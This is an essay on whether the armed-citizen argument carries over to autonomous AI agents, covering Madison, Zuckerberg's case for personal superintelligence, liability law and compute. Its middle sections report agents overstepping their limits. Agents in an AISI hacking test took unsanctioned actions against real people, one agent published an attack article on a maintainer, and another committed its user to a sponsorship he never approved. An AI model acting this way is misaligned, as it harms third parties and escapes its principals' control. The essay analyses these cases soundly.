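# Where the armed-citizen analogy breaks down for autonomous AI agents

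## The armed-citizen argument and its use for AI

The armed-citizen argument is that widespread ownership of weapons restrains rulers and criminals. A ruler has reason not to oppress a population he expects to shoot back, and burglars have reason to avoid every house if they can't tell which ones have guns. The best-known use of the argument was in the American debate of 1787 and 1788 over the new Constitution, when the Constitution's supporters used it to reassure people who feared a federal army. By 2026, people had made a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that if everyone has a powerful AI system working for them, no government, company or gang with its own AI can dominate the rest.

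People easily confuse the claim that armed citizens can resist tyrants with the claim that they can stop criminals. A handgun may well stop a burglar, but that is almost no evidence that handguns can stop a regiment. Much of the current argument over AI goes wrong because one side is talking about tyranny and the other about crime.

### Madison's arithmetic

Many Americans of the founding generation thought that governments tend to turn soldiers on their own people. *The Second Amendment*, by the legal scholars Lund and Winkler, describes the remedy that these Americans took from English history. A government should raise a paid army only against foreign enemies, and otherwise rely on a militia of ordinary civilians who supplied their own weapons and trained part-time without pay. But the Revolutionary War had shown that a country could not count on militias for its defence, so the Constitutional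 Convention gave the federal government almost unlimited authority to keep an army in peacetime. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, objected that this took away the states' main protection against the federal government.

James Madison answered fears of a federal army in *Federalist, no. 46*, published in a New York newspaper on 29 January 1788. He called the fear extravagant but granted it for the sake of argument, supposing that the federal government built the largest army the country could support and that this army was wholly devoted to it. He estimated that such a standing force (the permanent army and police at a ruler's command) could not exceed one hundredth of any country's population, or one twenty-fifth of the people able to bear arms. For the United States, that came to 25,000 or 30,000 men, who would face a militia of nearly 500,000.

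Madison's figures put the armed citizens' advantage at about 17 to 1 over the larger army and 20 to 1 over the smaller. His fractions also imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, with 625,000 to 750,000 people able to bear arms, so a militia of half a million would require between two thirds and four fifths of them to turn out. The more durable part of his reasoning is that both sides of the ratio scale with the population. A ruler with ten times as many subjects can support ten times as many soldiers but faces ten times as many armed citizens, so the ratio stays the same.

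A head count also has to account for how well each side fights. If one trained regular is as effective as five militiamen, the militia's advantage of 17 to 1 shrinks to a little over 3 to 1, and if a regular is as effective as seventeen, it disappears. Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, supplied the missing premise in the 29th of *The Federalist Papers*, where he wrote that an army cannot threaten liberty while a large body of citizens is "little, if at all, inferior to them in discipline and the use of arms". He was arguing for a select corps of well-trained militia, which suggests some doubt that the average farmer with a musket would be skilled enough.

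Madison's confidence rested on how the half a million armed citizens would be organised, more than on their number. He wrote that federal encroachment would alarm all the state governments, which would write to each other, agree on plans and direct the resistance together through officers they had appointed. He made the same point about Europe, where governments were afraid to trust their people with arms. He thought it "not certain" that those peoples would fail to free themselves with weapons alone, but he was sure that every tyranny in Europe would fall quickly if they also had local governments of their own choosing and officers drawn from the militia. Madison had a further reason for thinking the battle would never take place. An army of that size takes years to build, and the people would have to keep electing traitors and paying for the build-up the whole time.

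### What an AI agent is, and what it runs on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions itself, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money. Most agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A plain chatbot only replies with that text, but an agent has further software that turns the model's output into an action, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model, which then picks the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. For example, an agent fixing a bug can read the files, change a line, run the tests, and try something else if they fail, without anyone approving each step.

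*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, an AI agent from the company Anthropic that does software work usually left to skilled engineers. It adds that other agents do market research, build product prototypes and handle household tasks. A personal agent is an AI agent that works for one individual. In this report, "holder" means either that individual or the owner of a gun.

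Two people with the same agent can get very different amounts of work from it, depending on how much compute they have. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A developer uses a great deal of it once to train the model, and each copy of the agent then uses more with every step it takes. Someone with ten times as much compute as a neighbour can therefore run ten copies of the agent to the neighbour's one, or let a single copy work on a problem for longer.

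Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A supplier is the company or state that makes, runs or can withdraw an agent. The suppliers of most frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) keep the weights on their own machines, and customers use these models by sending requests over the internet, which the supplier can refuse. When a model has open weights, anyone may download the file, run it on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Downloading the file is cheap, but running a large model is expensive, so people who have the weights no longer need the supplier's permission but still need chips.

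The press and the industry often call this "open source". *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) explains the phrase as an industry term for making a technology's building blocks available for others to download, use and modify. Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and security, prefer "open-access AI". The distinction has some merit, because a programmer can read ordinary source code and see what it does, but nobody can read a file of weights that way, since it is a list of numbers.

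### Zuckerberg's balance of power

The fullest AI version of the argument comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which builds AI models. He published a short version in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, which the Washington Examiner summarised in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta published the longer version, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. It is about superintelligence, here meaning AI well beyond human ability.

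Zuckerberg starts from a fear of concentrated control. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* reports that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific dangers other people raise. In the essay, he reasons roughly as follows. Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour matches the aims it is meant to serve. People want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be aligned with all of humanity, and any such system would have to favour some people's values over others'. Perfecting one benevolent machine is therefore hopeless as a safety plan, and protection has to come from rivals who hold each other in check, as they do in markets and democratic institutions. He concludes that everyone should have a superintelligence of their own.

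The phrase "balance of power as the foundation of safety" means that the AI in other people's hands does most to keep one person's AI from doing damage. Zuckerberg holds this view and rejects the view that engineers make an AI system safe by building it correctly.

Meta therefore plans to give billions of people a personal agent that works around the clock, with a free version, an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, and a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. It also plans to release some models with open weights. Axios reported that Meta was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer, with a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 due within weeks.

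Zuckerberg's main example is a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, the advantages would cancel out, and courts would decide cases on their merits more than they do today, when one side can often afford a much better lawyer. Zuckerberg makes the same comparison for computer security and business.

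It is a good example, and it leans heavily on the courtroom. A court has a judge. Both sides get a hearing, neither wins by striking before the other has arrived, and officers of the state enforce the verdict. Equal lawyers produce fair results because all of that is already in place; without the judge, two superb advocates have nobody to persuade. Madison's militia comes into play only after such institutions have failed. The lawyer shows that equal tools can make a working institution fairer, which is worth having, and leaves open whether equal tools can restrain people who control the institution or ignore it. (The lawyers would not be quite equal either, if some clients win more compute at the auction.)

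In the essay, Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals over governments and companies, but also wants the police, the military and other defenders always to have more power than the people they guard against, and expects them to have more compute and sometimes better models. These aims are in tension, and they are compatible only in the way Madison described, where the state outmatches any one person or gang but the people together outmatch the state. That works if the power of many holders adds up and they can use it at the same time.

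The essay mentions weapons only as something that police and soldiers have more of, and it never mentions guns for citizens. Its vocabulary is access, empowerment, and checks and balances. Calling this an armed-citizen argument is an interpretation, though a fair one, since Zuckerberg lists government tyranny among the risks and offers wide distribution of a powerful tool as the protection. He also says the balance might break if one AI system improves itself faster than everyone else's. One difference from the armed-citizen case is that a personal agent that plans recipes, tutors children and watches over its holder's sleep is useful even if it never restrains anybody. If the comparison with guns fails, Zuckerberg loses a safety argument for distributing agents widely but still has several others.

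### Wroe's reply, and the wider quarrel

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a critic, introduced the gun analogy on 31 July in a reply to the newspaper article, three days after it appeared and before the long essay. *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026) opens with the gun-rights saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In the full text, which also ran as Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, Wroe calls the saying an ideological principle that the statistics on gun deaths do not support. Wroe then asks the reader to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad, and argues that this is roughly what Zuckerberg and others in Silicon Valley propose.

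Wroe doubts that a world in which everybody holds such power would settle into a stable balance, given how much effort the Cold War took with only two main players. Even if a balance eventually emerged, the transition might include a period of carnage, in computer security and elsewhere, that does lasting damage. This objection is the hardest to answer because it holds even if Zuckerberg is right about the eventual outcome. The August essay does offer one response, which is that AI companies would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the public got access.

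Wroe also argues that the alternative to unrestricted access is regulation by accountable, elected governments, and that nobody is proposing unlimited AI for the state and none for citizens. A follower of Madison would reply that elected governments are exactly what armed citizens are meant to keep in check. Wroe adds that people who download open weights can remove the safeguards, and that Zuckerberg in effect admits that balance cannot handle everything when he treats biological threats separately. Wroe grants that AI is more than a weapon and could do enormous good.

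Wroe addresses half of the armed-citizen argument, the claim that a good guy with a gun can stop criminals. Wroe says little about whether an armed people restrains its rulers, which was Madison's subject and is Zuckerberg's chief worry.

The comparison also persuades only people who already dislike guns. *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere* (Knighton, 2026), published the next day on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, accepts Wroe's analogy but concludes that everyone should have AI. Knighton objects that totals of gun deaths lump together suicides, murders, accidents and justified killings, and cites an estimate of between 500,000 and a couple of million defensive gun uses a year. Even taken at face value, Knighton's figures concern self-defense against crime and don't address whether armed citizens can restrain their rulers.

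Others had made the same comparison sympathetically. *OSD 384*, from the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, calls AI the frontier of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the American Constitution. The group reads the amendment as a general principle that dangerous technology should be decentralised and that its benefits will take care of its harms. Boyle (2025), in *The Right to Bear Technology*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had argued earlier that the amendment is the only one to guarantee Americans a particular technology, and that technology is by nature force. But Boyle writes about technology in general, and ends by urging Silicon Valley to build for the national interest, as it did with missiles and radar in the Cold War. This argument supports arming the state, which is nearly the reverse of Madison's. *Why Open-Weight AI Models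 Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, is closer to the original argument. It presents open-weight models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule.

Zuckerberg's critics have mostly focused on who supplies the AI. In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, Singapore-based researchers Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt point out that distributing AI through a private company need not disperse power, since it may make both users more capable and Meta more powerful. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) finds it odd to hear about decentralisation from one of five companies that own two thirds of the world's compute, and describes the plan as a machine god in every pocket, whether its owner is good, evil or indifferent. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions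 On Open Weights* takes a middle position. It allows that the "good guy with an AI" camp may turn out to be right, and expects that if the camp is wrong about hacking, governments will ban open weights long before society collapses.

### Seven conditions

The armed-citizen argument depends on certain things being true of guns, the people who hold them and the rulers those people face. Checking whether each condition holds for AI agents is more useful than asking whether AI is "like guns", a question that Wroe and Knighton together show is too coarse. Madison never listed these conditions, but his 1788 essay implies most of them.

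1. **Each use needs a person who decides on it.** A musket does nothing until somebody fires it. An army of 30,000 is therefore 30,000 people, any of whom may refuse an order, and a rising takes place only if a great many citizens choose to join.

2. **Force grows with the number of people.** Odds of 17 to 1 matter because each additional man adds about as much as the last. If force came mainly from something other than people, counting heads would predict very little.

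3. **Holders own the weapon and need no one's leave to use it.** Civilians in the eighteenth century, as Lund and Winkler note, kept at home the same weapons that they would carry in the militia. No ruler could disable them from a distance.

4. **The weapon serves whoever holds it.** A gun has no maker's instructions inside it and no loyalties. This cuts both ways, since a stolen rifle works just as well for the thief.

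5. **One holder can do only limited harm.** Reach is how much harm one holder can do, to how many people and at what distance. A murderer with a musket has a short reach, and the neighbours have time to respond. If a single holder could destroy a city, the decent majority would be no protection, because the damage would depend on the worst person in the population.

6. **The ruler depends on the same people who are armed.** They fill the ranks, grow the food and pay the taxes. Madison's would-be tyrant needs the public to go on supplying the army that will oppress it, and the public can stop.

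7. **Holders can organise.** Half a million people with muskets, each acting alone, are half a million small problems for an army. Madison had thirteen state governments to turn them into one large problem.

Limited harm differs from the other six, which explain how an armed people could restrain a ruler. It keeps the damage from arming everyone small enough to be worth accepting.

Historians and legal scholars dispute how well any armed citizenry, including America's, has met these conditions. In 1788, Federalists and Anti-Federalists disagreed about whether armed citizens could deter a federal government bent on oppression. The law of the time often barred black Americans from owning guns, and officials frequently recorded militia weapons in government registers. Both practices fit poorly with the idea of a whole people armed and beyond the state's reach. Lund and Winkler write that virtually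 no one thinks an armed populace could beat the modern American military in battle. The legal scholar Dave Kopel judges Madison more favorably in a commentary on *Federalist No. 46*. On Kopel's reading, Madison expected the people never to consent to a powerful permanent military in the first place, and that expectation proved correct for about a century and a half.

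## A gun needs a person to fire it, while an agent can act alone

The first of the seven conditions is that a person decides on every use of a weapon. Much of what keeps an armed population from constant bloodshed comes from the people holding the guns, and an AI agent can act without several of the restraints they provide.

### What the person holding the gun adds

A person using a gun has another chance to stop before each shot. A man who sets out to shoot his neighbour can change his mind on the road, at the door, or after the first shot misses.

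A shooter, even one with a rifle, also has to come within range of people who may shoot back. In the armed-citizen argument, burglars avoid houses that might contain a gun because of this risk. The fear of being shot works immediately, without police or courts.

Fatigue also limits what armed people can do. One person can guard one road for perhaps a day before needing sleep, and riots and feuds die down partly because the people in them get tired and go home. A small gang can't be everywhere or keep going for months without a break.

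Many people who could kill don't want to, and delegating the killing to a machine seems to weaken that reluctance. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), who found that people ask for more dishonest behaviour when they can give a machine a general goal than when they must specify each act. Machines also complied with fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did. These experiments tested dishonesty, so they apply to violence only by analogy. A similar effect is still plausible, because someone who gives a vague order doesn't have to picture the killing, and no human assistant is there to object.

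Finally, a gunman has a face and a name. Witnesses can describe him, the police can arrest him and a court can imprison him.

Risk and punishment combine in a simple calculation. An attacker who weighs the consequences goes ahead if

$$g > r h + p s,$$

where $g$ is what he gains, $r$ is the chance of injury on the spot, $h$ is how much that injury would cost him, $p$ is the chance that someone catches him, and $s$ is the cost of the punishment. Take some invented numbers. A robbery is worth $2,000. The robber faces a 2% chance of an injury he would pay $100,000 to avoid, and a 10% chance of a prison term he would pay $50,000 to avoid. His expected cost is $2,000 plus $5,000, so he stays at home. If he can send an agent to steal the money instead, nobody can shoot him and the injury term disappears. If the chance of tracing the agent to him is 1%, his expected cost falls to $500 and the theft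 pays. Punishment alone would stop him only if the chance of tracing him were above 4%.

All of this assumes that the attacker decided to attack. With agents, that is sometimes false.

### From the instruction to the act

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes an agent's work as a timeline. At time t<sub>0</sub> the user gives an instruction. At t<sub>1</sub> the agent breaks it into smaller goals, which it may revise as it works through the steps from t<sub>2</sub> to t<sub>n</sub>. The user made a decision at t<sub>0</sub>, but the harm may come many steps later.

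Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. Overnight the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instruction covered approaching people and arguably negotiating with them, but it didn't cover agreeing to a sponsorship, and he had no chance to refuse it because he was asleep.

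The user sees even less when several agents are involved. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial tools in which one instruction starts a team of sub-agents that act without the user confirming each step.

An agent can be made to ask a person before it acts, but people often approve dangerous requests. Claude Code used to ask by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request during each coding session was for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August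 Anthropic made that check the default on most of its subscription plans.

Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so ordinary users may be more careful than these results suggest. But you would expect a drop like the one from 17% to 5% if people were bored. Fatigue limits how much violence a person with a gun can do, but here it weakens the person meant to restrain the agent. The automated check is probably safer, but it means no human decides on most individual acts.

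### The AISI incident

An agent can do things its holder never decided on, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability, with 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

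Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These rates are weak evidence of how personal agents behave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately reduced the safeguards by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. A mistake in the set-up also made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI does not know to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

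However, nobody at AISI had told the agents to deceive or attack anyone outside the test, and in some runs they overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. A threat of retaliation works by persuading someone not to attack, but AISI had no plan to attack the people its agents targeted and bore them no ill will. At most, a threat could have made its staff more careful. Staff shut everything down within an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

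### Not knowing whose agent it was

Deterrence also requires victims to know whom to blame. That same month, an AI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A private holder has less reason to admit responsibility. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the free charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) reports that the agent's operator came forward only after six days, and anonymously. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared, and described supervising the agent with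 messages of five to ten words, including one telling it to respond without asking. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. Even after investigating at length, he, the victim, can't rule out that a person ordered it. This uncertainty gives malicious holders an excuse. A gunman can rarely claim credibly that the gun went off by itself, but an agent's holder can say the agent acted alone and may well be telling the truth.

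People may also be more willing to accept the excuse. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment in which people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less for a bad outcome than people who delegated to a human. The paper calls this a first indication, so the evidence is tentative.

### Spring guns

Some guns can fire without anyone holding them. A spring gun is one that someone has rigged to go off when a person trips a wire or opens a door. Landowners used spring guns against poachers and thieves, and courts had to decide who was to blame for the injuries.

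The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for about ten years. In June 1967 they tied a loaded shotgun to an iron bed and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the bedroom door and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa court upheld the verdict.

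The court reasoned that a landowner may not do with a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. If Briney had been standing in the bedroom, he would have had no right to shoot a man for stealing jars. The opinion quotes an earlier federal case, which held that the injury a trap-setter causes is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".

The opinion also lists people killed by spring guns, which fire with no one there to look first. One was a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and another was a boy at a chili stand. Iowans may own shotguns, but the state later made it an aggravated misdemeanour to set a spring gun that can seriously injure a person (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017).

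Blaming the trap-setter works well because a spring gun stays where he put it, usually on property with a known owner. In June 1775 a spring gun the British set in the powder magazine at Williamsburg wounded two young men who broke in. The townspeople knew whom to blame, and the royal governor fled to a warship. A spring gun also does only what its owner arranged, and the Brineys chose the door, the ammunition and the height of the barrel.

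Justice Larson, dissenting in *Katko*, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten one. He would have held owners who did not intend to kill or seriously injure anyone liable only for negligence. It is hard to argue that someone who aimed a loaded shotgun at a doorway had no such intention, but most holders whose agents do harm will not have intended any.

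### Whether the same rule can work for agents

Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, asked what *Katko* means for security robots, which guard a place much as a spring gun does. The *Katko* rule extends easily to anyone who deliberately uses an agent as a weapon. A holder who tells an agent to ruin a neighbour is in Briney's position, and the law increasingly rejects the excuse that the machine did it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's AB 316, as Yao notes, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that so many agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that whoever deploys one ought to know it could happen, an argument that each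 new incident strengthens.

Responsibility for unintended harm is harder to assign. Agency law makes people answer for what their human agents do within the scope of their authority, and lets the person they act for sue them if they are disloyal or careless. But an AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so the law has to place the duty on someone else.

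Yao would often place liability on the developer. An agent that chooses its own means to the user's goal resembles an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. An agent that abandons the user's goal resembles an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a substantial departure from the job, for which the employer isn't liable. In that case Yao would free the user of all liability and hold the developer liable for a defective design. *Operational Agency* likewise argues that a user's failure to step in does not excuse a developer whose design hid the sub-agents' conduct. Otherwise there may be nobody to blame, because the user had no control and the developer couldn't have foreseen the act. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls this a "responsibility gap".

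A 2005 federal statute shields American gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over other people's misuse of their products, which makes sense if a gun does harm only when a person fires it. If courts followed Yao, by contrast, the threat of legal consequences would fall largely on the companies that build agents. That might well make agents safer, but it would be product regulation and would have little to do with Madison's armed citizens. For now, rules on liability for agents are mostly proposals. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

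Any such rule also needs a way to find the human. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that existing identity schemes can show that an agent is genuine without tying its actions to a person who is liable for them. China has built a national system to make that link. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the system before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. One government agency knows who the person is, another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, and the businesses that deal with the agent learn neither. A legal authority has to compel both agencies to disclose what they know in order to identify the person behind an agent. The paper argues that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are useful, but that none of them identifies a person whom a victim can sue.

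Several of the paper's authors work for bodies that run the system, and they acknowledge two limits. The registered person may be a front for someone else, and a state that can compel both agencies can unmask anyone. The second limit matters a great deal to the armed-citizen argument, because a register that lets citizens hold one another to account also lets the ruler find out who holds which agent. This is the usual objection to registering guns. Making agents easier to trace helps their holders deter one another, but it also makes using the agents against a ruler more dangerous.

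In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that "thin" identity, the link from an AI's act to a human, isn't enough even if tracing is perfect. The human may be abroad, dead or too poor to pay. More importantly, even a careful human can't predict or watch everything an agent does. They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. They therefore also want "thick" identity, a way to tell apart AI agents with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves.

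Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and compute that a court could take away. An AI that needs those resources for its goals would then have a reason to obey the law, whether or not it cared about the law. This is an ingenious attempt to give AIs something to lose, as a gunman has. It works only if AIs value the company's assets more than what they would gain from a harmful act, and can't easily get compute elsewhere. An agent that exists for a single task, like those in AISI's test, may have no future budget to lose. Arbel and colleagues concede that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

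### The reply that people still set the goals

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the same article that humans must take responsibility because they create agents and give them their tasks. Both have a strong point. AISI's staff chose the task, opened the internet connection and had the filters turned off, and the overwhelming majority of the runs still went as they intended.

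Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million individual actions from everyday use of agents running on the company's models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. With experience, people seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Users also think harder about plans than about single steps, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them and only 3% of its requests for permission.

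These figures cover only one company's products, rely on Claude's own classifications, and come from a sample taken before the August change that removed most approvals by default. A rate of 0.8% also means about 8,000 irreversible actions per million.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, draws the opposite lesson from the same incidents. He points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly acted in ways their operators hadn't authorised, even though those developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Mitchell and Hobbhahn are mostly answering different questions. She is right that a person started each of these agents and can fairly be held responsible for it. But the armed-citizen argument depends on that person's restraint preventing the harmful act, and Hobbhahn argues that it often doesn't.

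### Whether holders of agents deter one another

Deterrence still works on a holder who means harm but expects the victim to trace the agent back to them. Such a holder no longer fears getting shot, so deterrence depends entirely on the chance of being identified. An anonymous operator with a rented computer has much less to lose from being identified than a wealthy company with a reputation to protect.

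Arming everybody may make matters worse when victims can't tell whose agent attacked them or whether anyone ordered the attack. A person who retaliates on a guess may hit a neighbour who did nothing, and who then has a real grievance and an agent to pursue it with. Courts have faced a small version of this problem with guns. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third man, nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, and California's Supreme Court held both liable. Holding every suspect liable is reasonable when there are two of them, but not when anyone with an internet connection could have sent the agent.

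Threats of revenge do little to prevent accidents, because nobody chose to cause them. Liability for carelessness can help, and so can defences that stop an agent regardless of who sent it. These defences protect their owners without deterring attackers. A burglar who fears being shot stays away from every house, but a burglar with an agent can send it to all of them. If the householders' agents keep it out, he has used only a little compute and can try again the next day.

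## Numbers of people versus amounts of computing power

The second condition of the armed-citizen argument is that force grows with the number of people. Muskets meet this condition because one person can aim and fire only about one gun at a time. A militia of half a million can therefore fire about half a million shots at a time, even if it has spare muskets. The number of AI agents doesn't depend on the number of people in this way, because anyone with enough chips can run ten thousand copies of an agent without having to recruit, train or persuade anybody.

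### A thousand workers for a day

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 copies of its model Claude had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the copies found, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", an enzyme system whose DNA has a repeating pattern like that of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. The run took about 20,000 agent-hours, which a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years to match.

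*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. Mestre also suspects that people steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the run is weaker evidence that agents can do original science. It is still good evidence about scale, because one research group got the labour of nearly a thousand workers for a day without hiring any of them.

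*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. It uses forecasts for high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to work out how many top-end chips could be made, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the most capable models of October 2026, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, which, running day and night, would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, close to the population of the world. These estimates compare hours worked, not the quality of the work, and slow construction of data centres could delay all of this.

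The same chips can therefore run a few tens of millions of strong agents or nearly two billion weaker ones, so the number of agents is a poor measure of force. Compute is a better measure, though still a rough one. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips can pass data to each other.

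### Madison's sum, with compute in place of men

To redo for agents the sum that gave Madison's militia its advantage of about 17 to 1, suppose that the total compute is $C$, that a share $s$ of it works for citizens, and that each unit of compute produces the same force $k$. Then

$$\frac{\text{citizens' force}}{\text{everyone else's force}} = \frac{k s C}{k (1-s) C} = \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The size of the population doesn't affect the balance of computing power. If 20% of the compute works for citizens, they are outmatched 4 to 1, whether there are three million of them or three hundred million. They would need 50% to draw level and about 94% to recover Madison's 17 to 1 advantage. An uprising in Madison's day could improve its odds by persuading more people to join. With AI agents, new recruits add only the compute they bring, and those who bring none have to share what the others already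 had.

This comparison counts only agents and ignores soldiers, tanks and crowds in the street. It also assumes that both sides have equally good models, that the citizens all work toward the same goal, and that twice the compute gives twice the force.

In practice, most compute is busy with something else, such as choosing advertisements, so assuming that all compute not working for citizens works against them gives the worst case for citizens. If citizens have a share $s$ of the compute, the ruler commands a share $r$, and the rest stays out of the fight, the ratio of the citizens' compute to the ruler's is $s/r$. Citizens with 20% would then have four times as much compute as a ruler with 5%. The result depends mostly on the other 75%, because a ruler who could take it over in a crisis would have four times as much as the citizens, even though the citizens' share had not changed.

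The assumption that force is proportional to compute is also doubtful. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. If citizens hold 20% of the compute and force grows only with the square root of compute, their disadvantage shrinks from 4:1 to 2:1. I expect returns to diminish fastest when many agents work on the same problem, so this effect would help the weaker side most when a few problems decide the contest. In surveillance, by contrast, a government with more agents than it needs to watch one city can use the rest to watch another.

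### Who has the compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

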